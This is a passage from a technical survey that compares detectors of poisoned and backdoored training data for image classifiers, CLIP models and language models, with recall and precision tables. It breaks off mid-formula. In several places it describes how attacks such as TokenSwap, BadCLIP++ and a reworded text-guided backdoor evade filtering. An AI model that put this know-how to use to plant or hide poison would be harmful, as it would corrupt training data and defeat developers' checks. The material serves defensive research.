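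An unusual clean photograph can also have a large residual, so SCR looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share. It models the residuals as two groups, one centred at zero and the other at a point it estimates. That point's distance from zero is the strength of the shift. SCR treats a class as suspicious if its shift is far stronger than the median across all classes. Within a suspicious class, it scores each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of the shift, and uses the reference images to set a threshold that about 1% of clean images should exceed.

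*SCR* includes experiments that replace or remove individual steps of its method. On TinyImageNet, average recall fell from 99.8% to 44.4% when the experimenters subtracted the class average instead of a separate reconstruction for each image, and from 99.8% to 25.5% when they scored images by the size of the residual instead of its direction.

Removing the class screen left recall unchanged, but SCR then flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images, depending on the dataset, far above the intended 1%. According to the paper, this happens because SCR fits the direction of the shift to the suspect images. Even in a clean class, it can find a direction in which those images look different from the references. The owner can therefore lose about half the images in any clean class that passes the screen by mistake.

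### A comparison of nine detectors

The same paper compares SCR with eight other detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of 500 images) and TinyImageNet (200 classes of 500). SPECTRE and FLARE use no clean data, while the others had 30 clean images per class. FLARE combines activations from several layers. SAM-Beatrix trains the network in a way that strengthens the backdoor's effect on activations, then applies Beatrix.

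Most tests used 1% or 5% poison, but five used less than 1%. Those five used the attacks TaCT, Adap-Blend and BAAT. BAAT is a clean-label attack whose trigger is a change to a visual attribute of the image. The table gives recall followed by the false positive rate, both as percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Detector | TaCT, CIFAR-100, 0.5% | BAAT, CIFAR-100, 0.1% | Adap-Blend, TinyImageNet, 0.3% | TaCT, TinyImageNet, 0.2% | BAAT, TinyImageNet, 0.25% |
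|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 100 / 0.98 | 100 / 0.11 | 98.67 / 0.30 | 100 / 0.56 | 100 / 0.27 |
| Confusion training | 95.20 / 1.50 | 98.00 / 1.80 | 85.00 / 3.92 | 99.50 / 1.58 | 0 / 1.66 |
| SPECTRE | 85.20 / 0.07 | 100 / 0.00 | 56.00 / 0.13 | 89.00 / 0.02 | 40.40 / 0.15 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 17.60 / 5.01 | 98.00 / 5.01 | 29.33 / 5.02 | 79.00 / 5.00 | 90.00 / 5.00 |
| AGPD | 0 / 0.06 | 0 / 0.15 | 97.67 / 33.43 | 98.00 / 36.00 | 96.80 / 36.93 |
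| Beatrix | 3.20 / 4.21 | 94.00 / 3.79 | 7.00 / 5.32 | 35.00 / 5.21 | 0 / 5.25 |
| PSBD | 2.80 / 1.39 | 0 / 1.58 | 3.00 / 3.60 | 9.00 / 3.41 | 0.40 / 2.77 |
| FLARE | 0 / 0.10 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.49 | 0 / 0.50 | 0 / 0.50 |
| SCAn | Class not found | Class not found | Class not found | Class not found | Class not found |

Several of these results are no better than random flagging. Against Adap-Blend, PSBD found 9 of the 300 poisoned images and flagged about 3,590 clean ones. Flagging the same share of the dataset at random, 3.6%, would have found about 11. In the TaCT test on CIFAR-100, Beatrix found 8 of 250 poisoned images, and random flagging at its false positive rate would have found about 10. FLARE found no poisoned images in any of the five tests, although it flagged some clean images in each.

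AGPD's high recall on TinyImageNet is of little use. Against TaCT, it found 196 of the 200 poisoned images but also flagged about 35,900 of the 99,800 clean ones. Its precision was 0.5%, less than three times the poison rate, and deleting the flagged images would have removed more than a third of the dataset.

Confusion training had high recall in four of the five tests, with precision between 5% and 24%, but found no poison in the fifth. SCR was the only detector that found nearly all the poison in every test. The next table gives SCR's results as numbers of images and adds the precision of discarding the whole target class, which an owner could do if told which class it was.

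| Test | Poisoned images | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | SCR precision | Precision of discarding the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT, CIFAR-100 | 250 | 250 | 488 | 34% | 33% |
| BAAT, CIFAR-100 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 48% | 10% |
| Adap-Blend, TinyImageNet | 300 | 296 | 299 | 50% | 38% |
| TaCT, TinyImageNet | 200 | 200 | 559 | 26% | 29% |
| BAAT, TinyImageNet | 250 | 250 | 269 | 48% | 50% |

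A precision between 26% and 50% is good at these poison rates. But in three of the tests, SCR was about as precise as discarding the whole target class, so it was useful there mainly for identifying that class. In the last two tests, it flagged more clean images than the target class contained, so some of them must have come from other classes. Retraining results suggest that many did. Networks trained on TinyImageNet without the images SCR flagged averaged 85.8% accuracy on the target class, which would be impossible if SCR had routinely removed nearly all of that class. In the TaCT tests, some of the false positives may be correctly labelled images with the trigger, which an owner would probably want removed.

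### How far to trust the comparison

SCR's developers ran the rival methods themselves, and their results can differ sharply from those reported by a method's inventors. When they tested confusion training against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, with 300 clean images and a 1% poison rate, it found none of the poisoned samples. Qi and colleagues, who invented confusion training, reported 92.7% recall against the same attack with 250 clean images and a 0.3% poison rate. The tests also differed in the number of correctly labelled images with the trigger, but the gap is large enough to suggest that implementation or tuning contributed.

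SPECTRE had an advantage because the experimenters gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. That explains its precision of about 90% against TaCT on TinyImageNet. Even so, in the BAAT test on the same dataset, it did worse than chance within the target class. Half the class was poisoned, so 250 images picked at random from it would have included about 125 poisoned ones, but SPECTRE found only 101.

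SCR assumes that the attacker targets a single class. It screens for a class that stands out from the rest, which could fail if an attacker poisoned many classes at once. The paper leaves that case to future work. SCR also needs a large clean reference set when there are many classes. At 30 images per class, it needs 300 images for CIFAR-10, 6,000 for TinyImageNet and 30,000 for ImageNet.

The five tests can't show how much of each failure is due to the low poison rate, because they all use difficult attacks. SCAn also failed to find the class for these three attacks on CIFAR-10, at poison rates of 1% or 2%. PSBD found only 0.2% of the BAAT poison there, at a poison rate of 1%. To isolate the effect of the poison rate, a tester would have to vary it for one attack on one dataset.

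The tests are also easier than their poison rates suggest. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have small classes, so the within-class rates range from 10% to 50%. The 0.1% tests of confusion training on CIFAR-10 are much harder in this respect, with a within-class rate of about 1%. The comparison includes no CIFAR-10 results for SCR below a 1% poison rate, so it is unknown whether SCR can find 50 poisoned images among 5,050.

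### RPP and unequal classes

Real datasets often contain far more images of some classes than others. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, compared their detector with twelve others on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class was larger than the other nine. The attacker relabelled images from the small classes as the large one. When the large class was 100 times the size of each other class, it made up 92% of the data. At a 0.1% poison rate, only 0.11% of the images in that class would be poisoned, compared with about 1% of the target class in ordinary CIFAR-10.

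RPP adds random noise to an image three times, records the largest change in any class's probability each time, and averages the three values to get a score. A backdoor tends to keep the prediction steady under noise, so a low score suggests that the image is poisoned. To set the threshold, RPP scores 100 clean reference images and uses roughly the lowest 5% of their scores.

Lin and colleagues required every attack in the comparison to succeed more than 90% of the time. They don't state the poison rate alongside the results, though they used 0.3% in several related experiments. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the detectors rank than of their precision at a particular poison rate.

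The differences were largest for the clean-label attack Narcissus. Six of the twelve other detectors did at best marginally better than chance when the large class was twice the size of the others. The table shows three of them, along with ASSET, RPP and TED, which tracks how an image's activations change from layer to layer.

| Detector | Recall / false positive rate, large class 2 times the size | Recall / false positive rate, large class 100 times the size |
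|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 8.3% / 7.7% | 0% / 1.2% |
| Activation clustering | 3.6% / 21.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Confusion training | 10.6% / 16.3% | 0% / 9.3% |
| ASSET | 89.0% / 6.2% | 5.2% / 2.2% |
| TED | 90.3% / 14.0% | 65.5% / 19.5% |
| RPP | 95.6% / 16.9% | 67.4% / 18.7% |

In the milder case, ASSET had the best ratio of recall to false-positive rate, flagging poisoned images at 14 times the rate of clean ones. At a 0.1% poison rate, that ratio would give a precision of only 1.4%. ASSET was also unreliable against other attacks. With the same class sizes, it flagged 30.5% of the images poisoned by an attack called Sleeper Agent and 29.4% of clean images, which is close to chance.

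Lin and colleagues attribute ASSET's failures partly to its use of small batches. At a poison rate of 0.1%, about 88% of random 128-image batches contain no poison, so the inner loop has nothing useful to pick out in them. Confusion training has a different problem when one class dominates, because the confused network assigns most images to that class. Its predictions then match the labels of clean images in the class, which makes those images look poisoned.

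The published proof that RPP always detects triggers above a certain size doesn't establish that guarantee. It shows that if the score is below a limit, the trigger must be at least that large, but it doesn't rule out a larger trigger with a score above the limit. The measured recall is more informative, and it fell as low as 52% for one attack when the large class was 100 times the size of the others.

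Lin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the false positive rate, which is about 6% with their settings. When the large class was twice the size of the others, the measured rate exceeded this limit for seven of the ten attacks and reached 24.7%. It still exceeded the limit for seven attacks when the reference images had the same mix of classes as the training data. One possible reason is that the network has trained on the suspect images but not on the references. Its predictions for clean training images may therefore be steadier under noise, which makes those images look poisoned. A tester can check for this by measuring the false positive rate on clean images from the training set.

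The number of reference images also limits precision. With 100 reference images, the strictest threshold RPP can set is their lowest score, and about 1% of clean images would fall below it even in the ideal case. At a 0.1% poison rate, that limits precision to about 9%. A false positive rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 clean reference images.

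## Detectors for image-caption data from the web

The detectors in the last two sections look for unusual images among those that share a label. Captioned images from the web have no labels, so a detector needs another way to choose which samples to compare. One method compares each image with the images closest to it in the model's own representation. Its inventors report that it works very well, but a later paper reports recall close to chance.

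### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for captions. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions together. For a batch of N pairs, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between image i and caption j. The loss for image i is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)],

where τ sets how heavily the loss penalises wrong captions that come close. The loss is low when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other N − 1, and a matching term does the same for each caption. If 300 patched images of different things all have captions about bananas, the easiest way to lower their loss is to place every patched image near captions about bananas.

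In a dataset of 3 million captioned images, nearly every caption is different, so there is no class of 5,000 images for a method like activation clustering to split in two. The dataset's owner could group captions by the words they contain, but each caption would belong to several groups, and the owner would have to search tens of thousands of groups.

### Scoring an image by its neighbourhood

*Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that needs no groups. According to the instructions for its code, listed on Ecosyste.ms as *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, poisoned images have unusually sparse neighbourhoods in the embedding space of a CLIP model trained on them, so standard outlier scores based on local density can find them. Detectors designed for labelled images often failed on the same data.

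One of these scores, the simplified local outlier factor, takes three steps:

1. Draw a random batch of training images and compute their embeddings with the trained CLIP model.
2. For each image x, find its k nearest neighbours in the batch and record r(x), the distance to the k-th. The example code uses k = 16.
3. Divide r(x) by the same distance for each neighbour o, and average the results:

score(x) = (1/k) Σₒ r(x) / r(o).

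An image scores about 1 if its neighbourhood is as crowded as those of its neighbours. It scores 2 if its 16th nearest neighbour is at a distance of 0.6 and each of its neighbours has its own 16th nearest neighbour at 0.3. The example code uses a refinement called DAO, which raises the ratio of distances for each neighbour o to the power of the number of dimensions in which the data vary around o. With five dimensions, the score of 2 becomes 2⁵ = 32. Doubling the radius of a five-dimensional ball also multiplies its volume by 32, so the refined score compares true densities.

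Patched images probably have sparse neighbourhoods because each batch contains so few of them, even though the model should place them close together, near the same captions. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 10,000 images contains one poisoned image on average, and its 16 nearest neighbours have to be clean images some distance away. At a rate of 1%, the batch contains about 100 poisoned images, which can be one another's neighbours and make the neighbourhood look dense. According to the code's instructions, the default settings are meant for a batch with the same poison rate as the full dataset, and a defender may need a small clean reference set if that rate isn't low. If this explanation is right, the detector works better when poison is rare, at least until the batch is large enough to contain more than k poisoned images.

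The method also requires the owner to train a CLIP model on the suspect data first. Computing distances is then quick, and the instructions describe the method as suitable for billions of samples, but training again on the cleaned data roughly doubles the training compute.

### What a high AUROC means for 300 poisoned pairs

Huang and colleagues reproduced Carlini and Terzis's backdoor attack using the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions images they could still download. The attack requires poisoning only about 0.01% of the image-caption pairs. Their code measures detection by AUROC and sets no threshold, so estimating precision requires assuming how the scores are distributed. The table assumes the two bell curves of equal width from the section on calculating precision, and 3 million pairs, of which 300 are poisoned.

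| AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Poisoned pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 2.2% | 270 | 66,900 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.05% | 150 | 1,500 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.1% | 270 | 3,000 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 0.0006% | 150 | 19 | 89% |

To find the half of the poisoned pairs that are easiest to detect, an inspector would look at ten clean pairs for each poisoned one at an AUROC of 0.99, but only one clean pair for every eight poisoned ones at 0.999.

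Real scores are unlikely to follow a normal distribution this far into the tail, because web data contain many strange images. Huang and colleagues ran DAO on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison. The images it flagged included placeholders that websites serve when a photograph is no longer available, still paired with the original captions. If 1,000 such images scored above all 300 poisoned ones and every other clean image scored below them, AUROC would be 0.9997 but precision could not exceed 23%.

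Some of the flagged images may deserve removal even though they would count as false positives in a test with planted poison. One such group of 798 similar pictures, about 0.03% of the dataset, all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon". Huang and colleagues suspect that these pictures accidentally created a backdoor. They reconstructed a trigger from a public model trained on a larger set of captioned images, and report that it made the model choose this caption for 98.8% of ImageNet test photographs.

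### How TraceGuard works

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *TraceGuard* that a few poisoned samples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so these samples should have something in common even if each looks normal on its own. TraceGuard looks for these shared patterns with a public CLIP model that was not trained on the suspect data.

It computes six features for each pair. One, image-to-text support, finds the ten images most similar to image i and averages the similarity between caption i and their captions:

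support(i) = (1/10) Σⱼ similarity(caption i, caption j).

If a patched photograph of a dog has a caption about a banana, the public model still places it among other dogs because it has not learned the trigger. The captions of those neighbours mention dogs, so support for the banana caption is low. A second feature makes the same comparison in the opposite direction, from similar captions to their images. Two more measure other disagreements between the neighbourhoods of image and caption. The fifth counts how often a phrase from the caption recurs in the dataset, and the sixth measures how much support rises when that kind of phrase is deleted.

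TraceGuard then decides what to remove:

1. It combines the features into five rankings of the whole dataset and counts, for each pair, how many rankings place it in their top 10%.
2. It picks one ranking and considers removing its top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on up to 70%. For each share s, it calculates the contrast c, the average count inside the group minus the average outside, and chooses the share with the highest s × (c − 2), provided that c is at least 1.
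3. It looks for a better group, either pairs that share a phrase common among the suspects but rare elsewhere, or a small set at the top of a ranking followed by a sharp drop in the feature's value.

If the contrast is 4 for the top 1%, 3 for the top 5% and 2.2 for the top 10%, the formula gives 0.02, 0.05 and 0.02, so TraceGuard starts with the top 5%. On an attack called MP-Nav, the third step raised recall from 5% to 100% and cut the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

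### The comparison on 19 datasets

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard and three other filters (CLIPScore, VDC and the density method of Huang and colleagues) on 19 poisoned datasets. Eight datasets were for training CLIP-like models or image search, nine were for fine-tuning models that answer questions about images or describe them, and two came from attacks on image-only training. CLIPScore removes the pairs whose image and caption are least similar, as measured by a public CLIP model. VDC uses a multimodal language model to answer questions about the image and checks the answers against the text.

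The comparison doesn't list poison rates, but the share of data removed gives some of them away, since

share removed = recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p).

On BadCLIP++, a backdoor designed to be hard to notice, TraceGuard removed 5% of the data with 100% recall and a false positive rate of 4.72%, so p was about 0.3%. The next table lists recall and then the false positive rate, in percent, for five of the datasets. The rate for the patch attack assumes that TraceGuard removed 5% there too, and the rate for TokenSwap comes from a separate test with matching results.

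| Attack | Poison rate | Density score | CLIPScore | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 0.3% | 6.33 / 4.88 | 26.33 / 4.94 | 89.67 / 31.03 | 100 / 4.72 |
| Patch | 0.5% | 4.80 / 4.95 | 97.40 / 4.55 | 98.40 / 31.01 | 100 / 4.53 |
| MP-Nav | 0.6% | 10.00 / 2.68 | 0 / 5.09 | 0 / 23.41 | 100 / 4.45 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 5% | 4.00 / 4.67 | 9.11 / 4.82 | 74.65 / 65.52 | 100 / 5.26 |
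| TokenSwap | 50% | 5.07 / 7.13 | 6.27 / 3.87 | 18.93 / 15.80 | 92.13 / 7.87 |

CLIPScore did nearly as well as TraceGuard against the simple patch attack, because that attack pairs images with captions that don't describe them. CLIPScore failed when the captions were plausible.

### Why the two papers disagree about density scores

Across the 19 datasets, the density method had a mean recall of 7.4% and a mean false positive rate of 3.8%. It beat chance on eight of them, with a best recall of 50%. On the patch attack, the method flagged poisoned and clean samples at almost the same rate, which is the most surprising result because that attack also comes from Carlini and Terzis.

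The detector must have ranked the samples poorly, because the threshold can't explain this result. Li and colleagues appear to have flagged about 5% of most datasets, and at that false positive rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would find about 95% of the poison under the bell-curve assumption.

A more likely cause is the model that supplied the embeddings. The instructions on Ecosyste.ms call for a CLIP model trained on the images under test. Li and colleagues say they used official implementations where available, but they don't name the model they used with this detector, and their scenario rules out training on the data before filtering it. If they used a public CLIP model, it would not have learned the trigger. It would place a dog image containing the trigger patch among ordinary dog images, where the density is normal, so the detector would be expected to perform at chance.

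The poison rate may have contributed. The patch dataset's rate of 0.5% was about 50 times the rate for which Huang and colleagues designed the method. A batch of 10,000 would contain about 50 patched images, enough for each one's nearest neighbours to be other patched images if the model had learned the trigger. The method was also not designed for many of the 19 attacks. It examines only images, so it is unlikely to detect ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons the text. It flagged nothing in the ToxicTextCLIP dataset or in two others, and Li and colleagues do not explain why.

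The low recall is therefore good evidence about the method as Li and colleagues ran it, but weak evidence against the original claim. A tester could settle the question by scoring the patch dataset at poison rates of 0.01% and 0.5%, using both a CLIP model trained on that dataset and a public one at each rate.

### TraceGuard's precision at 0.01 percent

The table applies the mean recall and false positive rate of each filter to 3 million pairs with 300 poisoned.

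| Filter | Poisoned pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 295 | 161,000 | 0.18% |
| CLIPScore | 110 | 136,000 | 0.08% |
| VDC | 141 | 691,000 | 0.02% |
| Density score | 22 | 113,000 | 0.02% |

TraceGuard's precision of 0.18% is 18 times better than chance, but an inspector would still have to check about 550 flagged pairs to find each poisoned one. Deleting all the flagged pairs without inspection is more practical, since 95% of the dataset would remain.

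Even these figures are probably too favourable, because they assume that recall stays at 98%. The smallest share that TraceGuard considers in its second step is 1% of the data, or 30,000 pairs, which is 100 times the number of poisoned pairs. The third step could narrow down the suspects, but it requires a shared phrase to cover a set fraction of the initial suspects, and the 300 poisoned pairs would make up at most 1% of them.

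Li and colleagues also varied the poison rate of four attacks. TraceGuard detected none of the BadCLIP++ poison at any of the four rates tested between 0% and 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. In the main comparison, however, it detected all the BadCLIP++ poison at a rate of about 0.3%. The two tests used datasets with different samples, so the perfect result may depend on the particular clean data mixed with the poison. It also depends on the public model that computes the features, since recall on BadCLIP++ was 100% with one version of CLIP and 1% with another.

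On unpoisoned data, TraceGuard removed 5% of a sample from Conceptual Captions. When Li and colleagues mixed Conceptual Captions with equal amounts of data from three other sources, TraceGuard removed 41% of the Conceptual Captions data. An owner who combines several web sources could therefore lose much of one source even if nobody has poisoned the data.

High recall doesn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the ToxicTextCLIP poison, but the attack's success rate after training was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% without filtering. In a separate run, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%. An attacker who knows the method can also lower its recall. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, using two alternative wordings in the poisoned text cut recall from 100% to 13% without lowering the average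 success rate before filtering.

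## Detectors for language-model training text

Training text for a language model has no class labels, so a detector has to judge what is normal by other means, such as how predictable the text is, which words it contains, or how another language model rates it. These filters have caught older attacks with conspicuous trigger words, but in three studies from 2026 they found little of the poison and sometimes flagged clean text more often than poisoned text. The poisoned samples in all three studies looked ordinary, with no gibberish or openly harmful content.

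| Filter | What it takes as suspicious | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Text that a language model predicts poorly | A public language model |
| Training loss | Responses that the model in training predicts poorly | A model partly trained on the suspect data |
| Word frequency | Words that are far more common than in similar text | A reference set |
| Embedding outliers | Samples whose embeddings lie far from the others | A model that turns text into embeddings |
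| LLM judge | Whatever its instructions describe | A language model and a prompt |
| Influence | Samples that had an unusual effect on the model | The trained model and, for most methods, an example of the bad behaviour |

### Quality filters for web text

Developers already filter the web pages and code they collect for pretraining. A typical pipeline extracts the main text, identifies its language, applies quality rules and removes near-duplicates. These steps aren't designed to remove poisoned samples, but they might remove some.

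*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested output from Poison Fountain, a public service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to web crawlers. The filtering pipeline of StarCoder2, a set of models for writing code, passed 93.6% of the service's code samples, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. As a detector, the pipeline therefore had a recall of 6.4% and a false positive rate of 5.0%. At a poison rate of 0.1%, that gives a precision of 0.13%, only slightly better than the 0.1% expected from flagging samples at random. Not every sample from the service is harmful, since human annotators found errors in only 66.5% of the code they checked.

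The rules mostly concern format. Zhang and colleagues also tested a tool that traps crawlers in endless pages of generated text, and a small change in punctuation raised the share of its pages that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. They found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and one page in FineWeb, a pretraining set built from that archive. These documents make up a tiny share of each collection, and their presence doesn't show that they changed any model.

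### Perplexity and training loss

If a text has L tokens and a language model gives token xₜ the probability p(xₜ) after reading the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/L) Σₜ log p(xₜ)].

Perplexity over a whole sample is good at revealing an odd word in a short sample or a long stretch of gibberish, such as the random tokens in the documents of Souly and colleagues, but a single odd word in a long sample barely affects it. For example, four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64 have a perplexity of 8, the same as if each had a probability of 1/8. Adding a nonsense word with a probability of 1 in 262,144 to the end raises the perplexity to 64, but adding the same word to a 200-token text with a perplexity of 8 raises it only to 8.4.

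A loss filter makes nearly the same calculation, but only for the response, given the instruction, and with the model in training instead of a public one. A response that doesn't suit its instruction should be hard to predict, like the label "airplane" on an image of a frog with a trigger patch. Wan, Wallace and colleagues applied such a filter to instruction data in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), flagging the samples with the highest loss.

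Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested both filters on data related to three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TweetEval (the sentiment of tweets) and FalseReject (harmless requests that models tend to refuse). They calculated perplexity with GPT-2, an older public model, and loss with a model trained for two passes over the poisoned data. The training sets were 2% to 10% poison, but they scored the filters on equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples.

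| | MMLU | TweetEval | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison rate in training | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Median perplexity, clean | 24.7 | 233.1 | 92.4 |
| Median perplexity, poisoned | 20.7 | 59.0 | 34.8 |
| AUROC of high perplexity | 0.414 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| Recall of high perplexity, with at most 5% false positives | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| AUROC of high loss | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Flagging 5% of the samples at random would have found about 5% of the poison, so flagging high-perplexity samples did worse than chance on all three datasets. The loss filter did even worse. On TweetEval and FalseReject, practically every poisoned sample had a lower loss than every clean one, so the poison looked more normal than the clean text. The model had probably already learned the attacker's pattern, just as the image classifiers in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* learned to recognise poisoned images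 by their trigger. Wu and colleagues suggest that flagging low values instead of high ones might help. A later section covers how to interpret an AUROC near zero.

Each result comes from a single training run. Even if a filter of this kind caught every poisoned sample, its precision would be only 2% at a poison rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

A single threshold also works poorly when a dataset mixes sources, because the clean medians differ. A threshold of 100 would flag more than half of the clean tweets but fewer than half of the clean exam questions, so in a dataset that combined the two, the filter would largely separate tweets from exam questions. The owner should therefore set a threshold for each source, which is possible only if the dataset records where each sample came from.

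### Outliers among text embeddings

An embedding filter looks for texts whose embeddings lie apart from the rest. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, the study with 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign samples from the first section, tested three anomaly detectors for text:

- CVDD learns a few vectors that describe the main themes of normal text, and scores each text by how far it is from them.
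- DATE trains a network on exercises made from the text itself, such as spotting replaced words, and treats text on which the network does badly as unusual.
- SIK converts embeddings into sparse features, most of which are zero, before it looks for outliers.

Each detector was run on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and the two together. Duplicate texts were removed separately for each of these inputs, and the most unusual 2% of the remaining texts were then flagged. Another method used an LLM judge to rate each instruction-response pair for qualities such as relevance, safety and respect for privacy.

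| Filter | Text examined | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Responses | 0.369 | 0.388 |
| CVDD | Instructions and responses | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| DATE | Instructions | 0.020 | 0.400 |
| SIK | Responses | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| LLM judge | Instructions and responses | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| CVDD and SIK | Instructions | 0 | 0 |
| DATE | Responses | 0 | 0 |
| DATE and SIK | Instructions and responses | 0 | 0 |

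Half of the ten configurations found no poison. Judging the others requires knowing the precision of random flagging, which depends on how many poisoned samples remained after deduplication. The figures reported for the best result, CVDD on responses, allow a good estimate of that number. They are consistent with 38 correct flags out of 103 and 98 distinct poisoned responses in the data. The precision of random flagging would then be 98 in about 5,138, or 1.9%.

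On that estimate, CVDD was 19 times as precise as random flagging, although it missed 60 of the 98 poisoned responses. It wrongly flagged about 65 clean responses, a false positive rate of 1.3%. If this rate and its recall held at a poison rate of 0.1%, precision would be 2.9%. SIK found two poisoned responses with about 100 flags, the number expected from random flagging.

DATE's recall of 0.400 on instructions is apparently based on only five poisoned texts. The 100 poisoned samples seem to have shared five instructions, with 20 samples to each, so deduplication left five poisoned texts among about 5,045. DATE flagged about 101 texts and found two of the five. The test therefore accidentally had a poison rate of 0.1%, where chance precision is also 0.1%. Flagging 2% of the texts at random would find two or more of the five only about 0.4% of the time, so DATE's result is unlikely to be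 luck. But five texts are far too few to estimate recall, and the other two detectors found none of them.

Deduplication also changes how many samples a flag can identify. If the owner had removed every sample that used either flagged instruction, about 40 of the original 100 poisoned samples would have been removed, along with roughly 99 clean ones. An owner should therefore count repeated instructions before deleting duplicates, because the repetition itself may be suspicious.

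Draganov and colleagues applied four other outlier methods to text embeddings: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. They measured how well the attack worked after filtering, so the results don't give recall or precision. Their training sets were also wholly poisoned, and outlier methods need a clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The methods' failure on these sets is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform at 0.1% poison.

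### Word frequency and LLM judges

A word-frequency filter compares how often each word occurs in the suspect set and in a reference set. Draganov and colleagues divided each word's count in the suspect set by its count in the reference set, treating words missing from the reference set as occurring once. A trigger word that appears 500 times in the suspect set and never in the reference set would have a ratio of 500, and the filter would flag the samples that contain it.

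This filter and an LLM judge were each tested in two versions. The basic versions assumed a defender who suspects poisoning but doesn't know what kind. The basic word-frequency filter used an ordinary instruction dataset as its reference. The basic judge, GPT-5.1-mini, read 1,000 samples to identify suspicious themes, then removed every sample that matched one. The "oracle" versions had far more help than a real defender would. The word filter compared the poisoned set with a clean version of the same data, and the judge received a full description of the attack, including its target.

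The table shows results for four poisoned datasets, each with a different target, and for a dataset from earlier work with the conspicuous trigger word "BadMagick".

| Filter | Recall on the four poisoned sets | Flagged in a clean set | Recall on BadMagick | False positive rate on BadMagick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3% to 5.4% | – | – | – |
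| LLM judge, basic | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% | 100% | 6.0% |
| LLM judge, oracle | 1.4% to 5.8% | – | – | – |

No filter removed more than 6% of the poisoned samples, about the same share as such filters remove from clean data. The basic judge did worse than chance, flagging clean samples at least six times as often as poisoned ones. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a recall of 1.2% and a false positive rate of 7.8% would give a precision of about 0.015%, compared with 0.1% for random flagging.

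Both basic filters found all the BadMagick poison, but their precision would differ greatly when poison is rare. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the judge's false positive rate of 6.0% would limit its precision to 1.6%. The word-frequency filter's false positive rate is reported as 0.0%, which means less than 0.05% before rounding, so its precision would be at least 67% at the same poison rate. Draganov and colleagues attribute the judge's false positives to samples that lacked the trigger but were still objectionable, which an owner might also want to remove.

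The oracle filters also caught some attacks with no conspicuous trigger. The judge found all the poison in a dataset that teaches a model to behave like Hitler and in another about Israeli dishes, with false positive rates of at most 0.07%. The word filter found all the poison in the Hitler dataset but none in the other. In another test, 1,035 samples carried hidden messages encoded in answers to harmless questions. A GPT-5 judge given the code removed all of them and none of 1,035 ordinary samples. These results show that the judges can recognise subtle poison when told exactly what to look for, but a defender would already need to know about the attack to write those instructions.

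The basic versions would also have new problems at low poison rates. If 0.1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random 1,000 samples contain one poisoned sample on average, and 37% of the time they contain none. The judge would then often have to identify the theme from one example or none. The word filter's ratio also falls as the number of poisoned samples falls. If a trigger occurred once in each of 50 samples in a dataset of 50,000, its ratio would be only 50, and harmless features can reach similar values. In the experiments, this filter reacted to the formatting of code blocks.

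An LLM judge that rates each sample separately doesn't need to find themes, but the one in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* did no better than chance. The paper's figures are consistent with four correct flags out of roughly 235, which means the judge flagged 4.1% of the poisoned pairs and about 4.6% of the clean ones.

Language models used as judges to flag samples can struggle to identify defects even when told what kind to look for. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same definitions of factual and programming errors as their human annotators, then measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.92 among the human annotators, but only 0.16 to 0.57 between the models and the human labels.

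### Influence and gradient methods

Influence methods estimate what each sample did to the model. They start from the gradient of the sample's loss, which gives, for every weight in the model, how a small change in that weight would alter the loss. If g(z) is the gradient for training sample z, and g(r) is the gradient for a reference text r, then a training step on z with step size η changes the loss on r by about

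−η · [g(z) · g(r)].

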